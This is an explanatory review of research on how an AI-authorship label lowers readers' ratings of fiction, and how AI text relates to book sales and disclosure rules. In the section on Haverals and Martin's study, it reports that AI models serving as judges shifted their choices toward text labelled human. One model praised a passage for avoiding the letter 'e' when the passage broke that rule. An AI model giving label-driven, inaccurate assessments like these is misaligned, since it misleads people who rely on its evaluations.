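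Nothing reliably removed the penalty, but some of the experiments were too small to show whether anything reduced it. With 900 readers in four groups, the margin of error for a change in the penalty, which is an interaction effect, is about 0.26 standard deviations. That is larger than the penalty itself. In an experiment of that size, giving the AI a name and a face could have halved the penalty without producing a significant result. With 2,750 readers, the margin is still 0.15 standard deviations.

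There is firmer evidence that readers mark a story down about as much when they think a person wrote it with AI as when they think AI wrote it alone. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read one of five winning stories from a Writer's Digest competition, all presumably written by people. Readers who thought an AI had written the story rated its appeal 0.393 points lower than readers who thought a past participant had. When the story was labeled as written by a participant using AI, the drop was 0.390 points.

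The same team had earlier found no meaningful label effect on short stories in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), a preprint they withdrew in 2024.

### Does authenticity explain the drop?

Raj and colleagues think readers give AI-labelled writing lower overall ratings because the label makes it seem less authentic. They base this on mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case perceived authenticity.

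The method first measures how far the AI label lowers readers' ratings of authenticity. It then compares readers who saw the same label, to see how much higher the overall rating is for each extra point of authenticity. Multiplying the two numbers gives the indirect effect, and whatever remains of the penalty is the direct effect:

total effect = (effect of label on authenticity × link between authenticity and rating) + direct effect

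According to *The authenticity penalty*, the AI label lowered a story's score by 0.327 points in the pooled results. Lower authenticity ratings accounted for 0.292 points of that penalty, or 89%, and the remaining 0.034 was indistinguishable from zero. Each additional point of authenticity was associated with a score 0.611 points higher, so the 0.292-point drop implies that the label lowered authenticity by about 0.48 points.

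The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the experiment supports the conclusion that an AI label makes a story seem less authentic. The link between authenticity and appeal is only a correlation, because authenticity couldn't be assigned at random. Readers may dislike a story for some other reason and then call it inauthentic, or their answers about authenticity and appeal may both reflect one general impression.

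In one of the experiments, 2,753 readers rated a ChatGPT story on several qualities that might explain the penalty, and the AI label lowered their ratings on every one. The table shows the same analysis for four of them, using quality ratings for third-person stories, where the total penalty was 0.213 points.

| Proposed step | Effect of AI label on it | Link with quality | Indirect effect | Direct effect left over |
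|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | −0.440 | 0.462 | −0.203 | −0.010 |
| Effort | −1.229 | 0.363 | −0.446 | +0.233 |
| Emotional response | −0.389 | 0.370 | −0.144 | −0.069 |
| Meaningfulness | −0.363 | 0.370 | −0.134 | −0.079 |

If these were four separate causes, their effects would add up to a penalty of 0.927 points, more than four times the actual penalty. They overlap too much for the analysis to show which of them lowered the ratings, or whether any did.

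Effort alone explains more than the whole drop in quality ratings. Once the analysis holds effort constant, the AI label appears to *raise* quality by 0.233 points. Perhaps readers are impressed by an AI that seems to have worked hard. A more mundane explanation is that the analysis exaggerates the role of effort. Readers know that ChatGPT writes in seconds, so the label greatly lowers their ratings of effort. The analysis estimates the link between effort and quality from readers who saw the same label, and those who liked the story may have guessed that it took longer to write. That would inflate the link, which the analysis then multiplies by the large drop in effort.

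Mediation analysis is better at weakening an explanation than at proving one. In two experiments, Raj and colleagues asked readers whether AI threatened their sense of identity, and the answers didn't account for the penalty. Perceived authenticity did account for it in every experiment that measured it, so it is a good candidate for the cause. To show that it is the cause, researchers would need an experiment that changes how authentic a text seems while keeping the label the same.

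### Low expectations

Readers may also expect a machine to write badly and then notice the faults they expect. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) describes an older experiment in which people read identical metaphors credited to either a famous poet or a computer program. People found the metaphors more meaningful and understood them faster when they were credited to the poet, so a label can affect how people read a text as well as how they judge it.

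In a study first released in October 2025, Haverals and Martin used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings, in Barbara Wright's English translation, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. 556 people and 13 AI models then chose which of two passages better matched a given style. Each person judged five pairs with no labels, with true labels or with the labels swapped. The table shows the share of choices that went to GPT-4.

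| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. All 13 models leaned towards the text labelled as human. In a second study, 14 models each wrote their own versions of the 30 exercises and judged the versions written by all 14. Swapping the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points.

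Among people, GPT-4's small lead disappeared under true labels, though its 47.8% share is too close to half to count as a reversal. The labels therefore had a larger effect here, relative to the text, than at Villanova. One likely reason is that people saw both labels side by side, while each Villanova reader saw only one. Another is that the human label named Queneau, a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plain labels and found a similar shift, but only with AI judges. The task also asked which passage fitted a style, and people can answer that without liking either passage.

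The models had to explain their choices, and their explanations changed with the label. One exercise bans the letter "e". Wright's version follows the rule, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it was labelled correctly and 64% of the time when it was labelled as human, and one model praised it for avoiding the letter. People chose it less often when it was labelled as human (18%) than when it was labelled correctly (39%), but with just over 30 people in each group, that difference could be chance.

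Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned this habit from human writing and from training on human feedback. If so, the models' choices are evidence that people often speak of AI work this way, but they don't explain why people do.

If low expectations cause the penalty, praising AI's abilities should shrink it. Raj and colleagues tested this with articles praising AI's emotional or cognitive skill. The articles changed readers' beliefs but did not measurably change the penalty. This result does not rule out low expectations as the cause, because each comparison between two of the four reading groups included only about 760 people, too few to be sure of detecting even the complete removal of the penalty.

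*Beauty Is Human* cites research in which people rated an image without knowing its maker, then rated it lower after learning that an AI had made it. Knowing the maker could not have biased their first look, so at least for pictures, some of the penalty must come from people changing their judgement afterwards.

### Effort and lived experience

People often treat hard work as a sign of quality, a habit that psychologists call the effort heuristic. *Know Your Author*, by Todasco and Cesare, provides the clearest evidence that labels change beliefs about effort. Anthropic's Claude wrote both of its 200-word stories. Readers who saw a human name guessed that the author had spent 148 minutes on the story, while readers who saw Claude's name guessed 6 minutes. (These are geometric means, which keep a few people who guess "two months" from dominating the average.)

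Readers who thought the stories took longer to write also enjoyed them more, with a correlation of 0.37 among those who saw the AI label. But when perceived writing time fell 23-fold, the average rating fell by only 0.20 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Ratings should have fallen further if effort mattered as much as the correlation suggests, so the experiment is also evidence against effort as a powerful cause.

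Todasco and Cesare recommend varying how much effort readers think went into a story. Researchers could tell some readers that a person wrote it in ten minutes and others that it took three months. They could also tell some readers that an AI wrote a single draft and others that it revised a hundred drafts. If effort explains the lower scores, the story credited to the AI with a hundred drafts should score much closer to the one credited to a person who took ten minutes.

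Research on pictures gives some support to the effort explanation. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports that the AI label lowered judgements of skill and monetary value more than judgements of complexity or emotional intensity. Skill and monetary value are more closely tied to the work behind a picture than to how it looks.

Lived experience differs from effort. A novelist who has lost a parent may write a page about grief in an hour, and readers may value the page because the writer knows what it describes. In several of Raj and colleagues' experiments, readers thought that an AI author understood human feelings and experiences less well, and this perception accounted statistically for the penalty. This finding has the same weakness as the result on authenticity. The experiments that varied the characters are a better test, because an author's experience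 of human life should matter most in stories about humans, but their results were inconsistent.

### Objections to AI itself

Some readers may rate a story lower because they disapprove of how it was made. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* lists appropriation of artists' work, lost jobs and unclear copyright among the central objections to AI art, but notes that these objections don't cover all public reactions.

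Moral objection to AI fits the result on collaboration better than the other explanations do. A human co-author should raise expectations, add effort and supply some lived experience, so the other explanations all imply a smaller penalty for joint work. Someone who objects to any use of AI has no reason to be more lenient toward it. Raj and colleagues didn't report moral objection among the mechanisms they tested, so this is an inference. Readers may also have assumed that a person "using an AI model" left all the writing to it.

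Objections on principle should also make readers disagree more, since only some people hold them. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), disclosing AI help often increased how much people's ratings of the same text varied. Raj and colleagues' first four experiments allow 13 comparisons of creativity ratings for the same kind of text under the two labels, and the ratings were more spread out under the AI label in all 13. For stories with human characters, for example, the standard deviation rose from 1.17 to 1.31. Lower averages may explain part of this, because they leave ratings more room to vary before reaching the top of the scale.

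Readers' attitudes to AI also matter, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. *Know Your Author* also shows how AI enthusiasts treated stories labelled as human-written, which that report left out. For each standard deviation of extra warmth towards AI, readers were 1.17 points more willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written and 0.39 points more willing to recommend one labelled as human-written. So about a third of the apparent enthusiasm for AI stories was enthusiasm for stories in general, and the rest depended on the label.

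### A penalty for AI or a bonus for people?

The gap between the two labels could also arise because readers reward human authors and are neutral about AI. In the earlier reconstruction of the Villanova results, a story scores 103 with a human label and 100 with an AI label. If it would score 103 with no label, the AI label lowers its score by 3 points, but if it would score 100, the human label raises its score by 3 points and the AI label has no effect. Every reader in Villanova's Study 1 saw a label, so its results fit both cases equally well.

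For *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, Zhang and Gosline asked ChatGPT-4 and ten professional writers from a large consulting firm to write advertisements and campaign messages of under 100 words. Then 1,203 people rated the texts. Some were told nothing about AI or human authors, while others knew exactly how each text had been produced.

Knowing that a human expert wrote a text raised readers' satisfaction with it by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale, and raised the amount they said they would pay to use it by about 20%. Knowing that ChatGPT wrote a text lowered satisfaction by 0.05 points and the amount by 1%, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. ChatGPT's lead in satisfaction therefore shrank from 0.36 points to about 0.22 when readers knew the source. Zhang and Gosline concluded that people favour humans but aren't averse to AI.

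The satisfaction ratings are weak evidence for that conclusion because the difference between the bonus of 0.09 and the penalty of 0.05 is smaller than its standard error. The bonus and penalty differ more clearly in the payment figures, but the margins of error there look too narrow for groups of about 100 people, probably because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people. The human label also said "expert", so readers may have been rewarding expertise. Zhang and Gosline argue against this because readers who knew that experts had written some of the texts, but not which ones, gave no higher ratings. However, those readers couldn't credit any particular text to an expert.

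An unlabelled group also needs careful interpretation, because its readers make their own assumptions about the author. In *Know Your Author*, unlabelled readers guessed a writing time of 75 minutes, about half the guess for a human author but 12 times the guess for an AI. They seem mostly to have assumed a human author. Such readers learn more from an AI label than from a human label, which mostly confirms what they already assumed.

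Suppose a story scores 103 with a human label and 100 with an AI label. If 80% of unlabelled readers assume a person wrote it and the rest assume AI did, and they rate it accordingly, the unlabelled score is 102.4. The AI label then carries a penalty of 2.4 points and the human label a bonus of 0.6. If suspicion of AI spreads until only 30% assume a human author, the unlabelled score falls to 100.9, the penalty shrinks to 0.9 and the bonus grows to 2.1, even though readers feel the same about human and AI writing as before.

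The findings don't fit this reasoning neatly. The unlabelled ratings in *Know Your Author* were lower than those under either label, and Zhang and Gosline found a bonus in 2023, when readers had less reason to suspect AI. But if the reasoning is even roughly right, whether a study finds a "penalty" or a "bonus" depends partly on how much readers suspect AI at the time, and a label certifying a human author should become more valuable as AI writing spreads.

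Haverals and Martin's unlabelled group can't show whether the AI label lowers scores or the human label raises them either. Their readers chose between two passages with opposite labels, so any gain for the human label was an equal loss for the AI one. Seeing both kinds of work may even create a bonus for the human label. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, people found human-labelled pictures more creative after seeing AI-labelled ones.

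### Is the penalty a bias?

One side of this dispute holds that identical words deserve identical ratings, because a judgement of quality is about the text. Teachers mark exams without names for this reason. Haverals and Martin note that one school of literary theory, best known from Roland Barthes' essay "The Death of the Author", goes further and treats authorship as irrelevant to what a text means.

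Readers in Raj and colleagues' study rated prize-winning stories about 0.39 points lower because of an AI label that was presumably false. A writer wrongly suspected of using AI would lose the same amount for something she didn't do, and couldn't regain it by writing better.

The other side replies that a story is also something a person made and meant. Few people would call it prejudice to value a painting above a perfect copy, or to admire an essay less on learning that the student had copied it. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review that draws on the psychology of aesthetics, reports that learning about an artist's history, intentions or skill changes how people judge human art too, and raises their understanding and interest more than their pleasure. Readers who care who wrote a story are therefore not applying a special rule to machines. A story about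 a father's death may matter to them partly because one person is trying to tell another what it was like, and no one is doing that if ChatGPT wrote it.

Both arguments can be right about different questions. A reader can think a story is well written and still care less about it because nobody meant it, without contradiction. Absorption ratings describe the reader's own experience, so a reader whose attention drifted after seeing "ChatGPT" hasn't made a mistake by giving a lower one, but a lower rating for the same prose is harder to defend.

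Readers don't seem to separate how good a text is from how much they value human authorship. Raj and colleagues asked some people to judge a text's artistry and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. If readers were only valuing the human act behind the work, the penalty should have been much smaller in the second group, since machine authorship doesn't make a text less coherent. With 3,590 readers, Raj and colleagues could have detected a penalty about half as large in that group, but they found no reliable difference. At least some of the penalty on quality therefore looks like bias, even if readers have good reasons to want a human author.

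## Do ratings predict what people read and buy?

Ratings are a weak guide to what people buy. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found that readers gave a story lower ratings when they thought ChatGPT had written it, but offered about as much money to finish it. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, found that self-published novels with a lot of AI text sold about half as many copies as novels with none, though perhaps not because readers disliked the prose. Sears and Weisberg collected only ratings, so they couldn't test whether either of the effects they found also occurs in purchases.

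Prolific participants earn the same whether they rate a story 3 or 6, and they can use a low rating to express disapproval of AI. People who buy a novel usually pay for it after reading no more than a few pages, then spend several evenings reading it.

Buyers also choose between alternatives, so a small difference in liking can have a large effect on sales. Suppose a shopper values one thriller at $5.00 and another at $4.95, and both cost $4. If an AI label lowers the first thriller's value to the shopper by 2%, to $4.90, the shopper buys the second instead.

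### Bidding for the end of a story

Martin Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College in Maine, and Reed Johnson, a lecturer in Russian and East European studies there, recruited 654 American adults through Prolific in December 2024. They gave the participants a short biography of Jason Brown, an acclaimed fiction writer, and then an unpublished story presented as representative of Brown's writing. GPT-4 had written the story, and Brown had agreed to let them use the name. The researchers told half the readers that ChatGPT was the author and left the other half to assume that Brown was.

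Everyone read the same text, so the experiment measures only the label penalty. The story was under 1,000 words and was about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. It broke off as the professor began replying to a student who had used AI to find ideas for an assignment.

Participants then bid for the ending in two ways, by saying how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend typing out a text. Johnson (2025), in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*, and Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) both put the payment at $3.50, but the paper gives a base payment of $2.50 plus the bonus. Participants could bid only the bonus money, not the base payment.

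The researchers used a method that rewards honest bids. After the bids were in, they drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that much read the ending and paid the price drawn, not their own bid. Suppose the ending is worth 20 cents to someone. If they bid 10 cents and the price is 15, they miss an ending they would gladly have bought. If they bid 30 cents and the price is 25, they pay too much. Their best bid is therefore what the ending is worth to them. The price drawn was one minute of typing, and 542 people had bid enough to read on.

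The table shows some of the results. The last two rows are ratings from 0 to 10, which participants gave after bidding.

| Measure | Readers who assumed Brown was the author | Change with AI label | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money bid | 18.0 cents | −0.2 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Typing time bid | 2.34 minutes | −0.04 minutes | 0.25 minutes |
| Time spent on the first part | 162 seconds | −4 seconds | 13 seconds |
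| "The narrator sounds authentic" | 6.88 | −0.79 | 0.35 |
| "This story deserves to be published in a top literary journal" | 4.58 | −0.78 | 0.38 |

The AI label lowered the story's score on an index of all seven ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, which is close to the usual label penalty, but it barely changed the bids. Abel told The Bowdoin Orient (*Creative machine*, 2026) that this "really surprised" the two researchers.

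Ratings predicted spending to some extent, accounting for about 8% of the variation in bids. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher bid 4.8 cents more on average. At that rate, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should lower bids by only 1.3 cents, which makes the measured drop of 0.2 cents less surprising. The margin of error was 2.5 cents, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 2.8 cents to a rise of 2.3. The expected fall of 1.3 cents is well within that range.

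Abel and Johnson's experiment therefore rules out a large effect on bids, but it can't distinguish between no effect and the small one the ratings imply. They would have needed about 4,800 people to have a good chance of detecting a 1.3-cent drop. If ratings translate into bids at the same rate in the Villanova experiment, ChatGPT's quality lead there, about a fifth of a standard deviation, would be worth roughly one cent.

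After the bidding, 37% of participants said they would have paid more for a human author than for an AI one, and 62% said the author would have made no difference. Those who favoured a human most often said that human writing means more, followed by concern for writers' livelihoods. This group rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation lower, yet their bids differed little between labels. Johnson concluded that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are".

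A group of about 240 people is too small to support that claim. Half a standard deviation is worth 2.4 cents, which is less than the margin of error of about 4 cents for a group that size. Some people in the group may well not act on what they say, but the bids don't show this.

Some features of the design may also have hidden a difference. Participants set their bids with a slider that started in the middle, which may have drawn both groups towards the same figure. They bid halfway through the story, when someone who wants to know what the professor decides may pay to read on regardless of who wrote it. A reader who dislikes AI fiction would more likely refuse to start a story than stop halfway, but the experiment didn't allow participants to refuse at the start. Abel and Johnson acknowledge this, and add that people may pay extra for human writing when others can see them do it.

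The AI label lowered the share of readers who remembered who had said a certain line, from about 86% among those who assumed Brown was the author to about 80%. The difference is barely larger than its margin of error, but it suggests that some people read the AI-labelled story less carefully, even though they spent about as long on it.

### What sells on Amazon

Tuhin Chakrabarty, who also led the experiment with fine-tuned models, and a partly new team studied book sales. They took a random sample of self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and left out books that had hardly sold. They analysed 14,419 books using daily sales figures from one of the five biggest publishers.

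None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text, so the team used Pangram, the commercial detector from the fine-tuning experiment. Pangram divides each chapter into stretches of text and labels each one. A book's score is the share of stretches with any label other than "Human Written":

AI score = 100 × flagged stretches ÷ all stretches

A novel with 60 flagged stretches out of 200 would score 30%. The team called any score above 25% "substantial" AI text. The table covers each book's pre-orders and its first 90 days or so on sale. The last column is calculated from the shares, with 100 as the average for all books.

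| AI text in the book | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Copies per book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 114 |
| Light (up to 25%) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 95 |
| Substantial (over 25%) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 61 |

Pangram's maker reports that it wrongly flags 0.04% of human texts and misses 0.14% of AI texts. Random errors at that rate would almost never lead Pangram to flag more than 25% of a human-written novel, but it could flag many passages by an author whose style resembles AI prose.

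Undetected AI text may be a bigger problem. In the fine-tuning experiment, Pangram missed nearly all the fine-tuned passages, which readers liked best. The sales study used a newer version of Pangram, but if that version has the same weakness, some of the most appealing AI novels are in the "none" row, and the table understates how well AI books sell.

### Why lower sales don't measure dislike

Since none of the books had an AI label, a label penalty can't directly explain their weaker sales. Dislike of the prose is also a doubtful explanation, because most people buy a novel before reading it. They base the choice on the cover, the description, the price, the reviews and whether they know the author. Bad prose can hurt sales through the free sample, reviews or readers avoiding the author's next book, but a poor cover can also hurt sales.

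People who publish AI novels also often release books faster, which can reduce sales per book. Chakrabarty and colleagues identified 385 author names that continued to release books with substantial AI text after their first. Of these, 287 published more books per month than before, and the most prolific released dozens a year. If an author has 3,000 loyal readers who each buy three of the author's books a year, the author sells 9,000 copies. That averages 3,000 copies per book across three new novels but only 300 across 30, even if readers like every book equally. The team cites a New York Times report on "Coral Hart", who released more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of at most about 250 per book.

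Timing could also create a gap. Suppose 100 human novels sold 20 copies each in 2023, and in 2025 another 100 human novels and 50 AI novels sold 10 copies each. Human novels would average 15 copies and AI novels 10, even though the two sold equally well in 2025. A similar effect probably influences the table, because AI text became more common over the period while revenue per book fell.

It can't explain everything, however. The team also ranked each book's early sales against those of other books in the same genre and quarter. Books with substantial AI text made up 20% of the sample but only 10% of those ranked in the top 5%, so they did worse even against books released at the same time.

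Star ratings give slightly more direct evidence of what buyers thought. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel ran an AI detector on 1,000-word previews and found that books flagged as AI had lower ratings and weaker sales. This is the reverse of the Villanova text effect. But Sears and Weisberg used short stories, not novels, and many of the flagged books may be careless work by people who wanted to publish as much as possible.

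What people do after they start a book would be better evidence. If readers dislike AI prose, fewer of them should finish an AI novel or buy its sequel. Amazon tracks pages read by members of Kindle Unlimited, its subscription service, but the publisher's data doesn't separate those readers from people who bought the book.

Some AI novels sell very well. The best seller in the study sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's cut. Books with substantial AI text made up almost none of the copies sold in early 2023 and about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Many people are buying AI fiction, whatever they think of it in principle, presumably often without knowing it.

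### Do authors have to say that they used AI?

Authors who disclose that they used AI risk lower ratings, and those who hide it probably won't be caught, since most readers can't identify AI writing. Suppose hiding AI use raises a novel's income by 3%, and one hidden case in 100 is exposed. Hiding it then pays unless exposure costs the author more than three times what the novel earns. An author with a publishing contract could easily lose that much. Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated. A producer with 21 pen names can drop the exposed one and keep publishing under the others.

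The 3% is a guess based on ratings, but authors care about sales. If Abel and Johnson are right that the label hardly affects spending, labeling AI books honestly costs little in sales, but labels will also do little to help human writers compete. Johnson doubts that labels can stem the flow of AI books. Abel and Johnson noted in 2025 that nobody had studied how labels affect book sales. A retailer could test this by showing an AI label to a random half of the shoppers who open a book's page.

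The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't require AI-written novels to carry a notice to readers. Its disclosure rule for text covers writing that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A separate rule requires companies such as OpenAI to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it. The act set both rules to start in August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to give existing systems longer to comply with the marking rule. Someone browsing for a novel wouldn't see a hidden mark, and the mark may not survive rewriting.

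In September 2023, Amazon began requiring anyone who published through Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, to tell the company about AI-generated text, images or translations, even if they had been heavily edited. Authors didn't have to disclose AI help with editing or brainstorming. Amazon didn't show the disclosures to shoppers, so an author could follow the rule without readers learning that a book contained AI-generated material. This may be why Abel and Johnson write that retailers have started to require labels, while Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, describes platforms' disclosure measures as voluntary.

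Some readers accuse books of being AI-written even without a label. Dibia examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 non-fiction Amazon bestsellers and found accusations of AI authorship in 4.4% of them. The share was 6% for gardening books and 35% for books about generative AI, though the second figure is only 13 of 37 reviews. Some reviewers pointed to evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing, which a human could also have produced. The book with the most accusations still had a 4.1-star rating, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

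Human authors could label their own books instead, and the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has introduced guidelines for doing so. But anyone can print a false claim of human authorship, so the label is worth little unless someone checks it. Its value also depends on whether readers continue to care who wrote a book. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* calls it an open question whether the label penalty will last, shrink or reverse as AI writing becomes more common.

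### What it means for writers

Luke Kennard, who teaches creative writing at the University of Birmingham, responded to the Villanova study in the Guardian. According to Il Foglio, he rejected the comparison of AI to a tool such as a spell-checker or thesaurus and called AI an existential threat. He described it as predictive code built on a vast store of stolen texts and run in data centres that do terrible harm to the communities around them.

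Weisberg disagrees, pointing out that AI can already write short stories that people consider at least as good as human ones, and thinks we should update our view of what it can do. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Weisberg also thinks people still have reasons to write beyond the finished product, such as expressing themselves, reflecting and making meaning.

Kennard and Weisberg are mostly arguing about different things. A story can be absorbing even if the model that wrote it was trained on stolen books, so high ratings don't answer Kennard's objection, and the objection is no reason to doubt the ratings. Weisberg's defence works well for someone who writes a novel for its own sake and loses nothing if ChatGPT can write a better one, but it doesn't help someone who makes a living from romance novels. Holloway, writing for independent authors, raises the same problem,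 that people may still write to express themselves but find their work harder to sell.

The sales study gives Kennard some support on income, even if readers don't prefer AI novels. Suppose readers buy 1,000 novels a month, 10 copies each of 100 novels by human authors. Then 50 AI novels appear, each selling half as many copies as a human one. If total sales stay the same, each human novel now sells 8 copies and each AI novel sells 4, so human authors lose a fifth of their sales even though readers like their books more.

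Chakrabarty and colleagues call this dilution. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books in their sample that sold in a given quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew ninefold. That comparison exaggerates the problem because the sample contains only books released since 2023, so all were new at first, but by the end many were older and their sales had presumably faded. The team avoided this by also comparing books' launch periods. For books with no AI text, launch revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres between 2023 and 2025.

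The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where launch revenue for such books rose by 35%. AI text had spread latest and least in that genre, which is consistent with the dilution account. But a rise in fantasy's popularity would produce the same figures, and the team acknowledges that its comparisons can't prove cause and effect.

Abel and Johnson think cheap AI fiction might displace human writers, or some readers might pay extra for human work, as people do for handmade goods. The second outcome would require a reliable way to prove that a person wrote a book, and enough readers willing to pay extra. More than a third of their participants said they would, but bids of a few cents for half a story are weak evidence for either outcome.
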